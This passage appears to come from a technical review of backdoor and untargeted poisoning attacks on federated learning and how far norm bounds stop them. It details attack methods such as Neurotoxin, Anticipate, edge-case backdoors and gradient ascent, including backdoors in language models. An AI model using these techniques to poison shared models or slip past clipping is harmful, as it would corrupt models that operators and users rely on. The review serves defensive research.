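Lycklama and colleagues enforced the bound and tried three attacks that adapt to it. The first was a slightly improved version of projected gradient descent that lets the model move up to 20% beyond the permitted distance during training and enforces the exact limit only at the end of each pass through the data. The other two were Neurotoxin, which changes weights that honest clients rarely update, and Anticipate, which simulates later rounds of training. All three failed on both tasks.

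The bounds in this experiment were fairly loose. In longer runs, Lycklama and colleagues also used a bound of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. That bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, so the median length was between 0.16 and 0.57 on the digits and between 1.3 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10. The fixed bound of 4.0 on the digits was therefore at least about seven times the median, and the fixed bound of 5.0 on CIFAR-10 was roughly three to four times the median. A bound can be several times longer than a typical honest update and still work against one attacker in one round.

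These numbers don't transfer directly to other training setups. Sun and colleagues also trained on handwritten digits, but their clients used a different network and a learning rate ten times as high. Most of their honest updates had lengths below 2, so a bound of 4.0 would have been much closer to the honest lengths in their experiment.

Lycklama and colleagues also compared prototypical targets, which are inputs common in honest clients' data, with tail targets, which are rare or absent there. Their tail targets were European-style sevens with a horizontal bar, which the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, and Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker wanted it to label as trucks. Without a bound, honest training almost completely removed a prototypical backdoor within a few rounds, but the backdoor on European sevens survived for at least 200 rounds after a single malicious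 update.

Single-round attacks on rare inputs also failed when the server enforced the median-based bound, although attackers who participate repeatedly can still insert such backdoors. On the digits, that bound was at most a quarter of the fixed bound of 4.0, so this result doesn't show that the fixed bound would have stopped single-round attacks on rare inputs.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, reports similar results with a different kind of backdoor. The attacker added a small pixel pattern to images and used model replacement in a single round. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 99.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.6% of handwritten characters. Norm clipping reduced these rates to 0.0% and 0.5%. Trimmed mean also kept both rates below 1%, but with Krum the backdoor still worked on 75.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Dao and colleagues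 explain that Krum favours updates with near neighbours, and the scaled malicious updates are close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

Some details make these figures harder to interpret. Dao and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last 30 of 300 rounds, so a backdoor that worked for only a few rounds could also score zero. They also set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. If that includes norm clipping, it would weaken any single update. It is also unclear how many attackers acted together, because they assume that 10% of all clients are compromised and take part in the same round, but in the handwriting task that would be 355 clients in a round with 30 places. If several attackers did share the round, the result is stronger than RoFL's, which involved only one attacker.

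### When one round is still enough

Norm bounds succeed most clearly at stopping a lone client from replacing the model. This protection depends on having few attackers in the round, because compromised clients can split the scaled update among themselves. In the pasta example, full replacement requires an update of length 67. If five clients each send a fifth of it, each update has a length of only 13.3 and passes a bound of 15.

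Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this kind of split. With 5 compromised clients among 100, the malicious updates had norms no larger than those of ordinary updates, and the backdoor reached 50% accuracy after one round. In another experiment, with 1,000 clients per round and clipping, the attack remained effective with 50 attackers. But at a bound of 15, it failed for five of the ten backdoor sentences because they required changes that were too large.

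Random selection makes such a group unlikely unless the attacker controls many clients. If 1% of all clients are compromised and the server picks 100 per round, it will pick five or more compromised clients about once in 300 rounds. At 0.1%, this happens less than once in ten million rounds.

The bound must also be reasonably close to the length of honest updates. None of these single-round experiments shows exactly how loose it can be, but a bound of 67 would let one client carry out the whole replacement in the pasta example. Very tight bounds slow honest training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that clipping tightly enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced the model's normal accuracy, but they were clipping against 50 attackers in a round and adding random noise. Both Sun and colleagues and Lycklama and colleagues tested bounds against one attacker per round and found settings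 that stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.

The same bound may fail if the attacker can take part in more than one round. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 90% backdoor success rate against norm bounding with one attacker among 20 clients, but that attacker takes part in every round and knows all the honest updates. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes norm bounding as necessary against model replacement, but reports that its Anticipate attack can succeed under a tight bound with only a few opportunities.

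## What happens when the attacker takes part in many rounds?

A tight norm bound can stop an attacker who takes part in every round, as long as honest clients also hold examples of the inputs the attacker targets. The bound keeps the attacker's updates small, and the honest clients' updates counteract them each round. This protection weakens as the attacker's share of each round grows, and one attack has inserted a backdoor on an ordinary phrase with a share of only 1%.

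The one-parameter example from earlier shows why attacking in every round may not be enough. The nine honest clients keep pulling the parameter back towards 0, so one attacker with a bound of 3 can't push it past 0.67. With a bound of 5, the parameter would settle at 1.11. If the backdoor works only above 1, the attacker never succeeds with a bound of 3 but succeeds in the fourth round with a bound of 5. If the attacker takes part in only one round in ten, even a bound of 5 stops the backdoor from working. The parameter jumps to 0.5 and then halves in each honest round, so it is almost back to 0 before the next attack.

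### One attacker in every round

Sun and colleagues found a threshold of this kind on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They used digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and treated each person as a client. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens by 30 particular writers, about 300 images in all, as ones. Honest clients could hold the same sevens with correct labels, so their training worked against the backdoor.

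When one of the 30 clients in every round was an attacker, a bound of 3 stopped this backdoor but a bound of 5 did not. Adding a little Gaussian noise to every coordinate weakened the backdoor at a bound of 5 as well, without reducing overall accuracy much. The attack also became harder as the number of writers it covered increased from 10 to 50.

Sun and colleagues then compared two compromised fractions. If the attacker controls 3.3% of the clients, or about 112 people, one appears per round on average. At 0.33%, or about 11 people, one appears every ten rounds on average. They concluded that the backdoor becomes less successful once the attacker controls less than 1% of clients, but 1% can only be a rough threshold because they compared just these two fractions. They saw the same pattern with no bound and with a loose bound of 10, so a tight bound didn't cause the drop.

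### Better ways to use a limited length

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, proposed an attack that avoids the weights honest clients change most. A small number of weights account for most of the norm of an average honest update. The attacker finds the few percent of weights that moved most in the global model's latest update and trains the backdoor without changing them.

For example, suppose the attacker can add 0.1 per round to one of two weights. Honest clients undo half of any change to the first weight in each round, but 1% of any change to the second. The change to the first weight settles at 0.2 and the change to the second at 10. Even if the second weight affects the backdoor half as strongly, attacking it has the larger effect from the fourth round on, and the final effect is 25 times as large. After the attacker leaves, the change to the first weight halves every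 round, while the change to the second takes about 69 rounds to halve.

If the attacker avoids too many weights, it has too few left to build the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested this on next-word prediction with Reddit posts. They measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds its accuracy stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. In one test with 80 rounds of attack, the lifespan was 78 rounds for the ordinary attack, 187 when the attacker avoided 3% of the weights, and 22 when it avoided 15%.

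Anticipate, the attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, instead chooses an update by its effect several rounds later. The attacker starts with a candidate update and simulates averaging it with honest ones. It then simulates more rounds of honest training, using its own clean data to imitate the other clients. It adjusts the candidate to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(w_{t+i}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}(w_{t+i})\right]$$

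where $w_{t+i}$ is the simulated global model after $i$ rounds and the two terms measure errors on backdoor and normal examples. In the image experiments, $k$ was 9. The sum favours a backdoor that works fairly well in all nine simulated rounds over one that works perfectly at first and then disappears. The attacker needs realistic data for the simulation, but 100 images were enough for a fairly strong attack.

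Lycklama and colleagues tested both attacks, along with projected gradient descent, on the same digit and CIFAR-10 backdoors as in their single-round experiments, but with one compromised client taking part in every round. Without a bound, the backdoor's accuracy stayed above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. A bound of 1.0 on the digits and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 stopped all three attacks with hardly any loss of normal accuracy. At these bounds, the attacks' results differed by less than ten percent, so a cleverer choice of direction made little difference. The results differed more when the bounds were too loose.

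### More attackers in each round

Lycklama and colleagues then increased the number of attackers per round, with a bound of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The attackers split the malicious update among themselves. On the digits, the backdoor's accuracy was close to zero with up to 2 attackers among 30 clients (6.6%) and above 50% with 8 (26.7%). On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's accuracy was low with up to 2 attackers among 40 clients (5%) and above 50% with 20 (50%).

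The tight bound also removed most of the advantage that model poisoning has over data poisoning. In the single-round attacks without a bound, a compromised client multiplied its update by 30 or 100. With this bound, it can send an update at most 1.5 times as long as the median update. It can still choose the direction, but a client that trains normally on mislabelled data already produces an update that points towards the backdoor.

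Data poisoning's backdoor accuracy was at least 60% of model poisoning's on both tasks. For example, if model poisoning made the backdoor work on 50% of the target images, data poisoning would make it work on at least 30%. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues without a bound, data poisoning needed many times more compromised clients than model poisoning.

This makes data poisoning relatively more attractive to an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients but take over the software of only 0.01%, because the second requires breaking into each device. Under a tight bound, reaching ten times as many clients may well help the attacker more than being able to send any vector. The norm check can't exclude clients with poisoned data, because they follow the protocol and clip their updates as other clients do.

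### Do the experiments contradict each other?

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* claims that Anticipate works under a tight norm bound with few opportunities to attack, but Lycklama and colleagues found that the same attack failed. Zhang and colleagues also inserted backdoors under norm bounds. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Experiment | Attackers per round | Rounds attacked | Backdoor | Norm bound | Result |
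|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1 of 30 | Every round | Some writers' sevens read as ones | 3 | Stopped |
| Lycklama and colleagues, digits | 1 of 30 | Every round | Some writers' sevens read as ones | 1.0 | Stopped |
| Lycklama and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 40 | Every round | Green cars labelled as birds | 5.0 | Stopped |
| *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 100 of the first 500, at random | Images with a pixel patch labelled as ships | No value given | About 65% accuracy after the attack |
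| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 250 in a row | Dogs labelled as trucks | 1.0 | Lifespan of 279 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues, Reddit | 1 of 100 | 150 in a row | An insult after a short phrase | Smallest that didn't harm training | Lifespan of 154 rounds |

The two findings about Anticipate are compatible, mainly because they involve different backdoors. Honest clients have no images with the attacker's pixel patch, so their training does little to remove that backdoor. The language tasks in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* also use rare inputs, such as the phrase "pasta from Astoria is". When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the common images in their own tests, the backdoor got past the bound too.

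The attacker in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* also had a larger share of each round. With more than 20 clients per round, 100 attacks were no longer enough. The paper gives no value for the bound, so it is hard to say how tight it was. The paper's formula also limits the length of each client's whole model instead of its update, probably because of a slip in the notation.

The choice of metric doesn't explain the disagreement. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* averages the backdoor's accuracy over the rounds after the last attack, and reports 74% for Anticipate and 48% for an ordinary scaled backdoor. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments with the median-based bound, the backdoor's accuracy stayed below 10% even during the attack.

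The results of Zhang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others. Their backdoor affects common inputs, because dogs are one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Their bound was tight, because they chose the smallest one that had little effect on normal accuracy. The attacker's 10% share may explain the difference, since Lycklama and colleagues saw attacks fail at 5% and succeed only at much higher shares.

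This backdoor would also be easy to notice. The model's normal accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.3% during the attack with Neurotoxin, then rose to 78% by the time the backdoor had faded. An operator who tested each class separately would see that the model had started to label dogs as trucks.

The Reddit experiment is stronger evidence against the bound, because the attacker was only one client in 100. The attacker taught the model to complete phrases such as "black people are" with an insult. Even with the ordinary attack, this backdoor had a lifespan of 56 rounds. Zhang and colleagues count the phrase as a common input because its words are common in the data. But the whole phrase is rarer than its words, and honest users continue it in many different ways. Their updates may therefore oppose the backdoor less consistently than updates trained on correctly labelled sevens do. Still, the attack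 barely reduced normal accuracy in the other Reddit tests, so an operator would probably not notice it.

### How often the server would pick an attacker

In all of these experiments, the attacker gets far more influence than it would in a large deployment. Suppose there are a million clients, the attacker controls 0.01% of them, or 100, and the server picks 1,000 at random per round. Each client has a 0.1% chance of selection, so the chance that at least one attacker appears is

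$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

or about one round in ten. Two or more attackers appear together in about one round in 200. The chance that at least one appears in each of ten given rounds is less than one in ten billion.

Each update the attacker sends also has little weight. Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker sends about 100 updates out of a million. With a server learning rate of 1, each one moves the model by at most $B/1000$, so together they move it by at most $B/10$. The lone attacker in the experiment by Sun and colleagues could move the model that far in three rounds.

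Picking fewer clients per round doesn't change this total. With 100 clients per round, the attacker would appear in about one round in 100, but with ten times the weight. The gaps between appearances give honest clients time to undo the damage. When Zhang and colleagues let their attacker take part in every second round instead of every round, a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 51 rounds, down from 70. Their gap was one round, which is much shorter than the gaps in the example.

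Lycklama and colleagues base their case for norm bounds on the difference between attacking in one round and attacking in many. An attacker with a few devices will probably take part in at least one round, but the bound makes a single round of poisoning nearly useless. To take part in many rounds, they argue, the attacker would have to control more than 1% of clients, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices.

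Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that controlling many clients would be expensive. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their price of about $25 for a cheap phone, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, and buying 1% would cost $250 million. The attacker could infect existing phones instead, but would then have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud, or could change how apps behave on the infected phones.

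Altering apps affects only the infected phones, while a backdoor reaches everyone who uses the model, so a government that wanted to spread propaganda might think a backdoor worth the extra trouble. The limits of 0.01% and 0.1% are judgements based on surveys and discussions with experts, and nobody has measured them.

The calculation also assumes that every client is equally likely to be picked, but in practice the server can pick only clients that are available at the time. If honest phones were available 5% of the time and the attacker's devices were always available, a compromised fraction of 0.01% would give the attacker about 0.2% of the places. This is still only a fifth of the share in the Reddit experiment, so the argument from selection holds even if the estimate is fairly far off.

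### Fake clients and small federations

The cost argument fails if the attacker can create clients without buying or infecting phones. An attacker who added about 10,100 fake clients to a million real ones would control 1% of the total. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* proposes attacks of this kind on RoFL, but doesn't test them. It also suggests that fake clients could report very large norms to raise a median-based bound. Raising the bound this way would take far more fake clients, because the median moves little until the false reports approach half of the total.

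Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps fake accounts out, and argue that an operator who faces millions of them should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. This is sensible, but it means that protection against persistent attackers depends as much on the operator's checks on accounts and devices as on the norm bound.

Small federations are a problem even without fake clients. With 100 clients, one compromised client is 1% of the total. If the server picks 10 clients per round, the compromised client appears in one round in ten and has a tenth of the weight each time. The attacker in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* appears twice as often, so this one would need about 1,000 rounds to get the same 100 opportunities.

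Federations of hospitals or banks usually have at most 100 members, and all of them join every round, so a compromised member can attack in every round of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk there, because members sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in such federations, but they tested attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors.

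Contracts may deter a hospital from sabotage, but they do little against an intruder in its network. In a federation of ten equally weighted hospitals, that intruder would have a 10% share of every round, the same as the attacker in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. That attacker's backdoor got past a tight bound, so such a federation shouldn't rely on a norm bound alone to stop a persistent attacker.

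## Why do backdoors on rare inputs get past the bound?

Backdoors on rare inputs get past the bound because honest training does little to undo them. When a backdoor targets common inputs, honest clients have correctly labelled examples of those inputs, and their updates counteract it in every round. If no honest client has examples like the attacker's, each small change the attacker makes mostly stays in the model, so the attacker can build up the backdoor over many updates that all satisfy the bound.

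In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues call these edge-case backdoors. The attacker chooses its inputs from an edge-case set, a set of labelled examples in which every input $x$ satisfies

$$P_X(x) \le p$$

Here $P_X$ is the probability distribution of the model's inputs, and $p$ is a small positive number. The labels can be anything. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with zero probability because those are easier to detect.

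To check whether candidate images are rare, an attacker can run ordinary images through a trained network and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The attacker then fits a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to these outputs and calculates how likely each candidate is under that mixture.

Wang and colleagues created the Southwest planes and European sevens backdoors that Lycklama and colleagues used in their experiments. CIFAR-10 contains many planes but none from Southwest Airlines, so Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photos of them, shrank them to the dataset's format and added rotated copies. This gave the attacker 784 training images, all labelled "truck". The sevens come from Ardis, a collection of handwritten digits from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the attacker labelled them as ones. In a language task, the attacker labelled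 positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

Few users would trigger such a backdoor, but those users may belong to one small group, such as people who write their sevens with a bar. The operator is unlikely to notice it, because ordinary test data contain hardly any of these inputs.

### How the attacker trains the backdoor

The attacker mixes edge-case examples with ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Too few edge-case examples make the backdoor weak. Training on edge-case examples alone also weakened the attack in some tasks, and it made the update longer, a disadvantage under a norm bound. Wang and colleagues report good results when more than half of the examples are edge cases. That share can't be a strict requirement, because the attacker in their digit task mixed 66 Ardis sevens with 100 ordinary digits, or about 40% edge cases.

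They tried three ways of turning this data into an update. The last column gives the maximum distance they allowed from the global model during training on CIFAR-10, when the server clipped updates to a length of 2.

| Strategy | What the compromised client does | Distance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning only | Trains normally on the mixed data | No limit |
| Projected training | Trains on the mixed data but keeps returning its model to within a fixed distance of the global one | 2 |
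| Projected training with replacement | Stays much closer to the global model, then scales up the change before sending it | 0.1 |

### Results against norm clipping

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks against clipping on three tasks, with one attacker taking part in every tenth round.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Clipping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 200 | 10 | 2 |
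| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 2 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | 1.5 |

Both kinds of projected training got past clipping and, with careful tuning, every other defence in the study, including Krum. Clipping slowed data poisoning but did not stop it. A client that trains without projection on mislabelled data tends to produce a long update, which the server shortens, but the shortened update still adds part of the backdoor.

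In separate runs, Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in 100. They also tried selecting clients at random, with 0.5% to 5% of them compromised. Less frequent attacks took longer, but even very infrequent ones inserted the backdoor if training continued for long enough. These runs are weaker evidence about norm bounds because the paper mentions no clipping in them.

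The percentages are also high for a large deployment. In the CIFAR-10 task, 0.5% of clients is a single client, which the server would pick about once in 20 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01%, a fiftieth of that share, a realistic limit for model poisoning.

The CIFAR-10 attacker may have had extra weight as well. The server weights each update by the client's number of training examples. Honest clients had 250 images on average, while the attacker had 784 images of planes, even without any ordinary images. If it trained on all of them, it would have had at least 26% of the weight in a round with nine average honest clients. Clipping each update before weighting it doesn't limit this advantage.

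### When honest clients have the same images

If the attack works because the inputs are rare, it should weaken when honest clients have the same inputs with correct labels. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker all, half, or a tenth of the edge-case examples and the honest clients the rest. In all five of their tasks, the backdoor became less successful as the honest clients' share grew, but it was still fairly strong with an even split.

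An attacker who holds half of the images can have more influence on training than the honest clients who hold the other half. Suppose the attacker has 392 of the 784 Southwest planes and takes part once every ten rounds, while the other 199 clients have about two planes each. Over ten rounds with ten clients each, the honest participants train on about 195 correctly labelled planes, half as many as the attacker's 392 mislabelled ones. If the attacker has only a tenth of the planes, the honest participants train on about 350, more than four times the attacker's 78.

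### Do the 2019 and 2020 papers contradict each other?

Sun and colleagues asked in their title whether you can really backdoor federated learning, and found that clipping largely prevented backdoors. Wang and colleagues answered in their own title, "Yes, You Really Can". Both groups used the same handwriting dataset, so their experiments are fairly easy to compare.

| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
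|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,383, with 30 per round | 3,383, with 30 per round |
| Attacker takes part | In every round | In one round out of ten |
| Norm bound | 3 | 2 |
| Sevens that the model should read as ones | Written by 30 people in the dataset | Taken from Swedish church records |
| Correctly labelled copies among honest clients | Possible | None |
| Result | Backdoor stopped | Backdoor inserted |

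Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded under a tighter norm bound and with fewer opportunities to attack, so neither factor explains why the results differ. The difference probably comes from the choice of target, though the experiments may also differ in other ways.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking both common and rare inputs. Both attacks used the same network and norm bound, again 1.5 times the median length, with one compromised client taking part in every round. The backdoor on common inputs stayed below 10% accuracy, while the backdoor on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

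They also used random noise as an extreme case of a rare input. The model learned to assign the attacker's label to the noise samples almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds, despite the bound.

The comparison between planes and cars isn't perfectly controlled, because the attacker had 784 images of Southwest planes but only 30 of green cars. In the digit comparison, the attacker had 660 rare sevens and 310 common ones. The larger sets could have made the rare backdoors easier to learn.

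Their test with a pixel pattern on common inputs makes this less of a concern. Adding the pattern raised the backdoor's accuracy by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and more than 25 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 backdoor may still have worked on only about a third of the images, since accuracy without the pattern was below 10%. But the increase on both tasks supports the explanation.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Sun and colleagues showed that a norm bound can protect inputs that honest clients also have, and Wang and colleagues showed that it doesn't protect inputs that honest clients lack.

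### Why small changes add up

A simple classifier might give each image a score and answer "plane" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. One of its weights might apply to a feature that is 1 for planes in Southwest Airlines colours and 0 for all other images.

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the error on an example times the value of the feature. The feature is always 0 in honest clients' data, so their training never changes this weight. An attacker among 30 clients with a bound of 3 can lower the weight by 0.1 in each round the server picks the attacker. If a Southwest plane starts with a score of 2, the classifier labels it a truck after 21 such rounds.

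Those 21 rounds can be consecutive or spread over a year. In the earlier example with a single parameter, honest clients undid half of the attacker's change in every round, so an attacker who took part in one round in ten never succeeded. When honest clients don't undo the change, gaps between the attacker's rounds only delay the attack. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that infrequent attacks are slower but eventually work.

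In real networks, different features share weights, so honest training on other images also changes the weights that a rare backdoor depends on and gradually weakens it. When Lycklama and colleagues inserted a noise backdoor in a single round without a bound, it lasted for many rounds, but honest updates eventually overwrote it. For the backdoor to grow, each attack has to strengthen it more than honest training weakens it before the next attack.

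A single attack on a rare input still fails under the bound because one step moves the model too little. On the digits, the median-based bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86, so one client among 30 could move the model by at most 0.03 in a round. Over 75 rounds, that client's limit adds up to between 0.6 and 2.2.

Scaling matters much less for backdoors on rare inputs. Under the bound, data poisoning reached at least half the accuracy of model poisoning on the rare inputs, and about the same accuracy on noise. As with common inputs, the norm check can't exclude a client that only has poisoned data.

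In a large deployment, the attacker's steps would take much longer to add up. In 75 rounds with 30 clients each, the attacker in the digits experiment could contribute at most 75/30, or 2.5 times the bound. With a million clients, 0.01% of them compromised, the attackers would need about 25,000 rounds to contribute as much, even if honest training removed none of it. If 0.1% of clients had poisoned data, they would need about 2,500 rounds. These figures are rough because a different model might need more or less movement, but rare backdoors seem to be a greater danger in small federations and in long-running training.

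### How far away is a backdoored model?

Wang and colleagues' theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples also gives an upper limit on the weight change a backdoor needs. If an attacker can fool a model by slightly changing its inputs, a weight change within that limit can make the model give the same wrong answers on the original inputs.

The theorem concerns a fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer receives all the outputs of the layer before. Let $W_l$ be the matrix of weights in layer $l$, and $W_l'$ the matrix after the attacker's change. All other layers stay the same. Under the assumptions below, there is a backdoored network with

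$$\|W_l - W_l'\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the length of the input changes that fool the original model, and $|\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of inputs that the backdoor covers. The quantity $\rho_l$ measures how distinct the examples' inputs to layer $l$ are. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are these input vectors, one for each example, including the clean examples whose answers should stay the same. It is near zero if one row is almost a linear combination of the others.

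The proof constructs new weights for one layer. For each backdoor input, the changed layer must produce the original layer's output for the adversarial version of that input. For each clean example, its output must stay the same. The later layers then give the wrong answer on the backdoor inputs and their usual answers on the clean examples. Many weight matrices can satisfy these conditions, and the proof uses the one closest to the original.

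If the backdoor covers four inputs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\rho_l$ is 1, the limit is $0.5 \times 2 / 1 = 1$. With a bound of 3 and 30 clients, one attacker can move the model that far in ten rounds if honest training doesn't move it back.

The limit is much larger if a backdoor input looks like a clean one. When the layer receives almost the same vector for both, it is harder to change the answer for one without affecting the other. For two examples with perpendicular unit vectors, $\rho_l$ is 1. If the cosine is 0.98 instead, $\rho_l$ falls to about 0.14 and the limit becomes seven times as large. Wang and colleagues take this as indirect support for choosing unusual inputs.

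### What the theorem implies for a norm bound

The theorem measures the change by the operator norm, which is the greatest length a matrix can give a vector of length 1. A norm check uses the L2 norm of all the entries, which can be larger, but the steps of the proof give the same limit for the L2 norm.

The theorem assumes that every layer's matrix has an operator norm of at most 1 and that the network uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It also assumes that the vectors layer $l$ receives are linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. In the CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the only fully connected layer has 512 inputs. There are 784 images of Southwest planes alone, so the theorem doesn't cover their own experiment.

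When its assumptions hold, the theorem can show that a bound is too loose. If $B$ times the attacker's weight in the average is larger than the limit, a single update could produce a backdoored model. To calculate that update from the proof, the attacker would need to know the vectors for all the clean examples, and the attack would work only if the honest updates in that round didn't disturb the result.

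But the theorem can't show that a bound is tight enough, because a different change to the weights might create the backdoor over a shorter distance, and an attacker who takes part repeatedly can move the model further than the bound on a single update. It also doesn't cover later training. The theorem helps explain why backdoored models can be close to the current one. The lack of honest examples explains why the attacker can reach those models in small steps and why the backdoor then lasts.

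### Could a tighter bound stop these backdoors?

A bound tight enough to stop these backdoors would probably also stop the model from learning rare data from honest users. Suppose an honest user writes barred sevens and labels them correctly, while an attacker labels barred sevens as ones. Their clients have the same small influence on the model, and both rely on repeated small updates. The norm check tests only the length of each update, so it can't allow the honest user's updates and exclude the attacker's.

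Lycklama and colleagues connect the success of these backdoors to research on memorisation. Datasets of natural images and text contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars photographed from odd angles. Some theoretical work suggests that a model has to memorise such examples to handle them well, and an attacker can use the same ability to store a backdoor.

Experiments with smaller networks support this. Wang and colleagues found that backdoors were easier to insert into a wide version of their image network than into a thin one. Smaller versions of their tweet classifier were also harder to backdoor than larger ones, but they did worse at the normal task.

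Adding random noise to the global model has a similar drawback. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it weakened the backdoor but also reduced overall accuracy. With more noise, accuracy fell further on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary images. This defence would therefore most harm the users whose rare inputs most need protection from the attacker.

### Artificial triggers in newer attacks

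An attacker can also create rare inputs by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to common images. It then trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Unlike an edge-case backdoor, which relies on naturally rare inputs, this kind works only if somebody adds the trigger to the input when the model is in use.

Several newer attacks adapt the trigger to the model. Dao and colleagues describe A3FL, in which a compromised client computes a 5-by-5-pixel patch and shares it with the others. In another attack, IBA, the attacker trains a separate network to generate the trigger. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that honest updates still dilute fixed-pattern backdoors. Its attack keeps adjusting the trigger to minimise the effect of honest updates on the backdoor, and it performed well on image and language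 tasks under six defences.

Most of this newer work provides only indirect evidence about a plain norm bound. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photos of faces, and trained a hair-colour classifier to output "black" whenever a face had them. They tested plain averaging and four robust methods, none of which was a simple norm bound. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round.

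In their simpler baseline attack, the malicious clients trained on a mixture of clean and altered photos and didn't scale their updates, which were therefore about as long as honest ones. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 77% of test images for one network and 92% for another. A norm bound slightly above the honest lengths would have left these updates almost unchanged, so it probably wouldn't have helped much. Sunglasses aren't especially rare, though, and part of the success probably comes from the attackers' 25% share of every round.

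In an earlier experiment with a smaller share of attackers, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) compromised 10 of 100 clients, and the server picked 10 clients per round (*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*). With plain averaging, ordinary training on images with a trigger gave the backdoor an average success rate of 71% to 75% on CIFAR-10.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can depend on very few layers. In a small five-layer network, replacing one layer's poisoned weights with clean ones removed the backdoor, and copying that layer's poisoned weights into a clean model installed it. Under an L2 bound, an attacker could use the whole permitted length on such a layer. They didn't test their attack against a plain norm bound, and they say it may not support large scaling factors when the server strictly limits distances.

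*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) reports a backdoor that remained effective under norm-based clipping of gradients, but in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different information about the same people. The server there doesn't average updates to one shared model, so we can learn little from this result about the bound $B$.

There is even less evidence for large language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which several clients jointly trained a language model to follow instructions. The poisoned data made up less than 10% of the training data and was spread across otherwise honest clients. The backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing federated defences failed to catch it. It isn't clear whether those defences included norm clipping. But clients that train normally on poisoned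 data don't need to send unusually large updates, so a norm check would catch little.

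## Does the bound stop attacks that aim to ruin the model's accuracy?

A norm bound stops untargeted attacks when very few clients are compromised, but it can fail completely when attackers make up a sixth of all clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that when up to 1% of clients were compromised, these attacks lowered the accuracy of a model with a norm bound by less than one percentage point in most settings. When about 17% were compromised, a newer attack lowered the accuracy of some models with a norm bound to that of random guessing.

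Untargeted attacks damage the model on ordinary inputs, so honest clients' updates repair some of the damage in every round, as they do with backdoors on common inputs.

### How a short update can lower accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed an attack called projected gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse. The attacker starts from the current global model $w_t$ and some correctly labelled data from the compromised clients. Ordinary training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the error on each batch of data. The attacker changes them in the opposite direction, so the error rises. If this produces a model $w'$, the attacker takes its difference from $w_t$ and rescales it to the length of the bound:

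$$\Delta = B\,\frac{w' - w_t}{\|w' - w_t\|_2}$$

All the compromised clients in the round send this vector.

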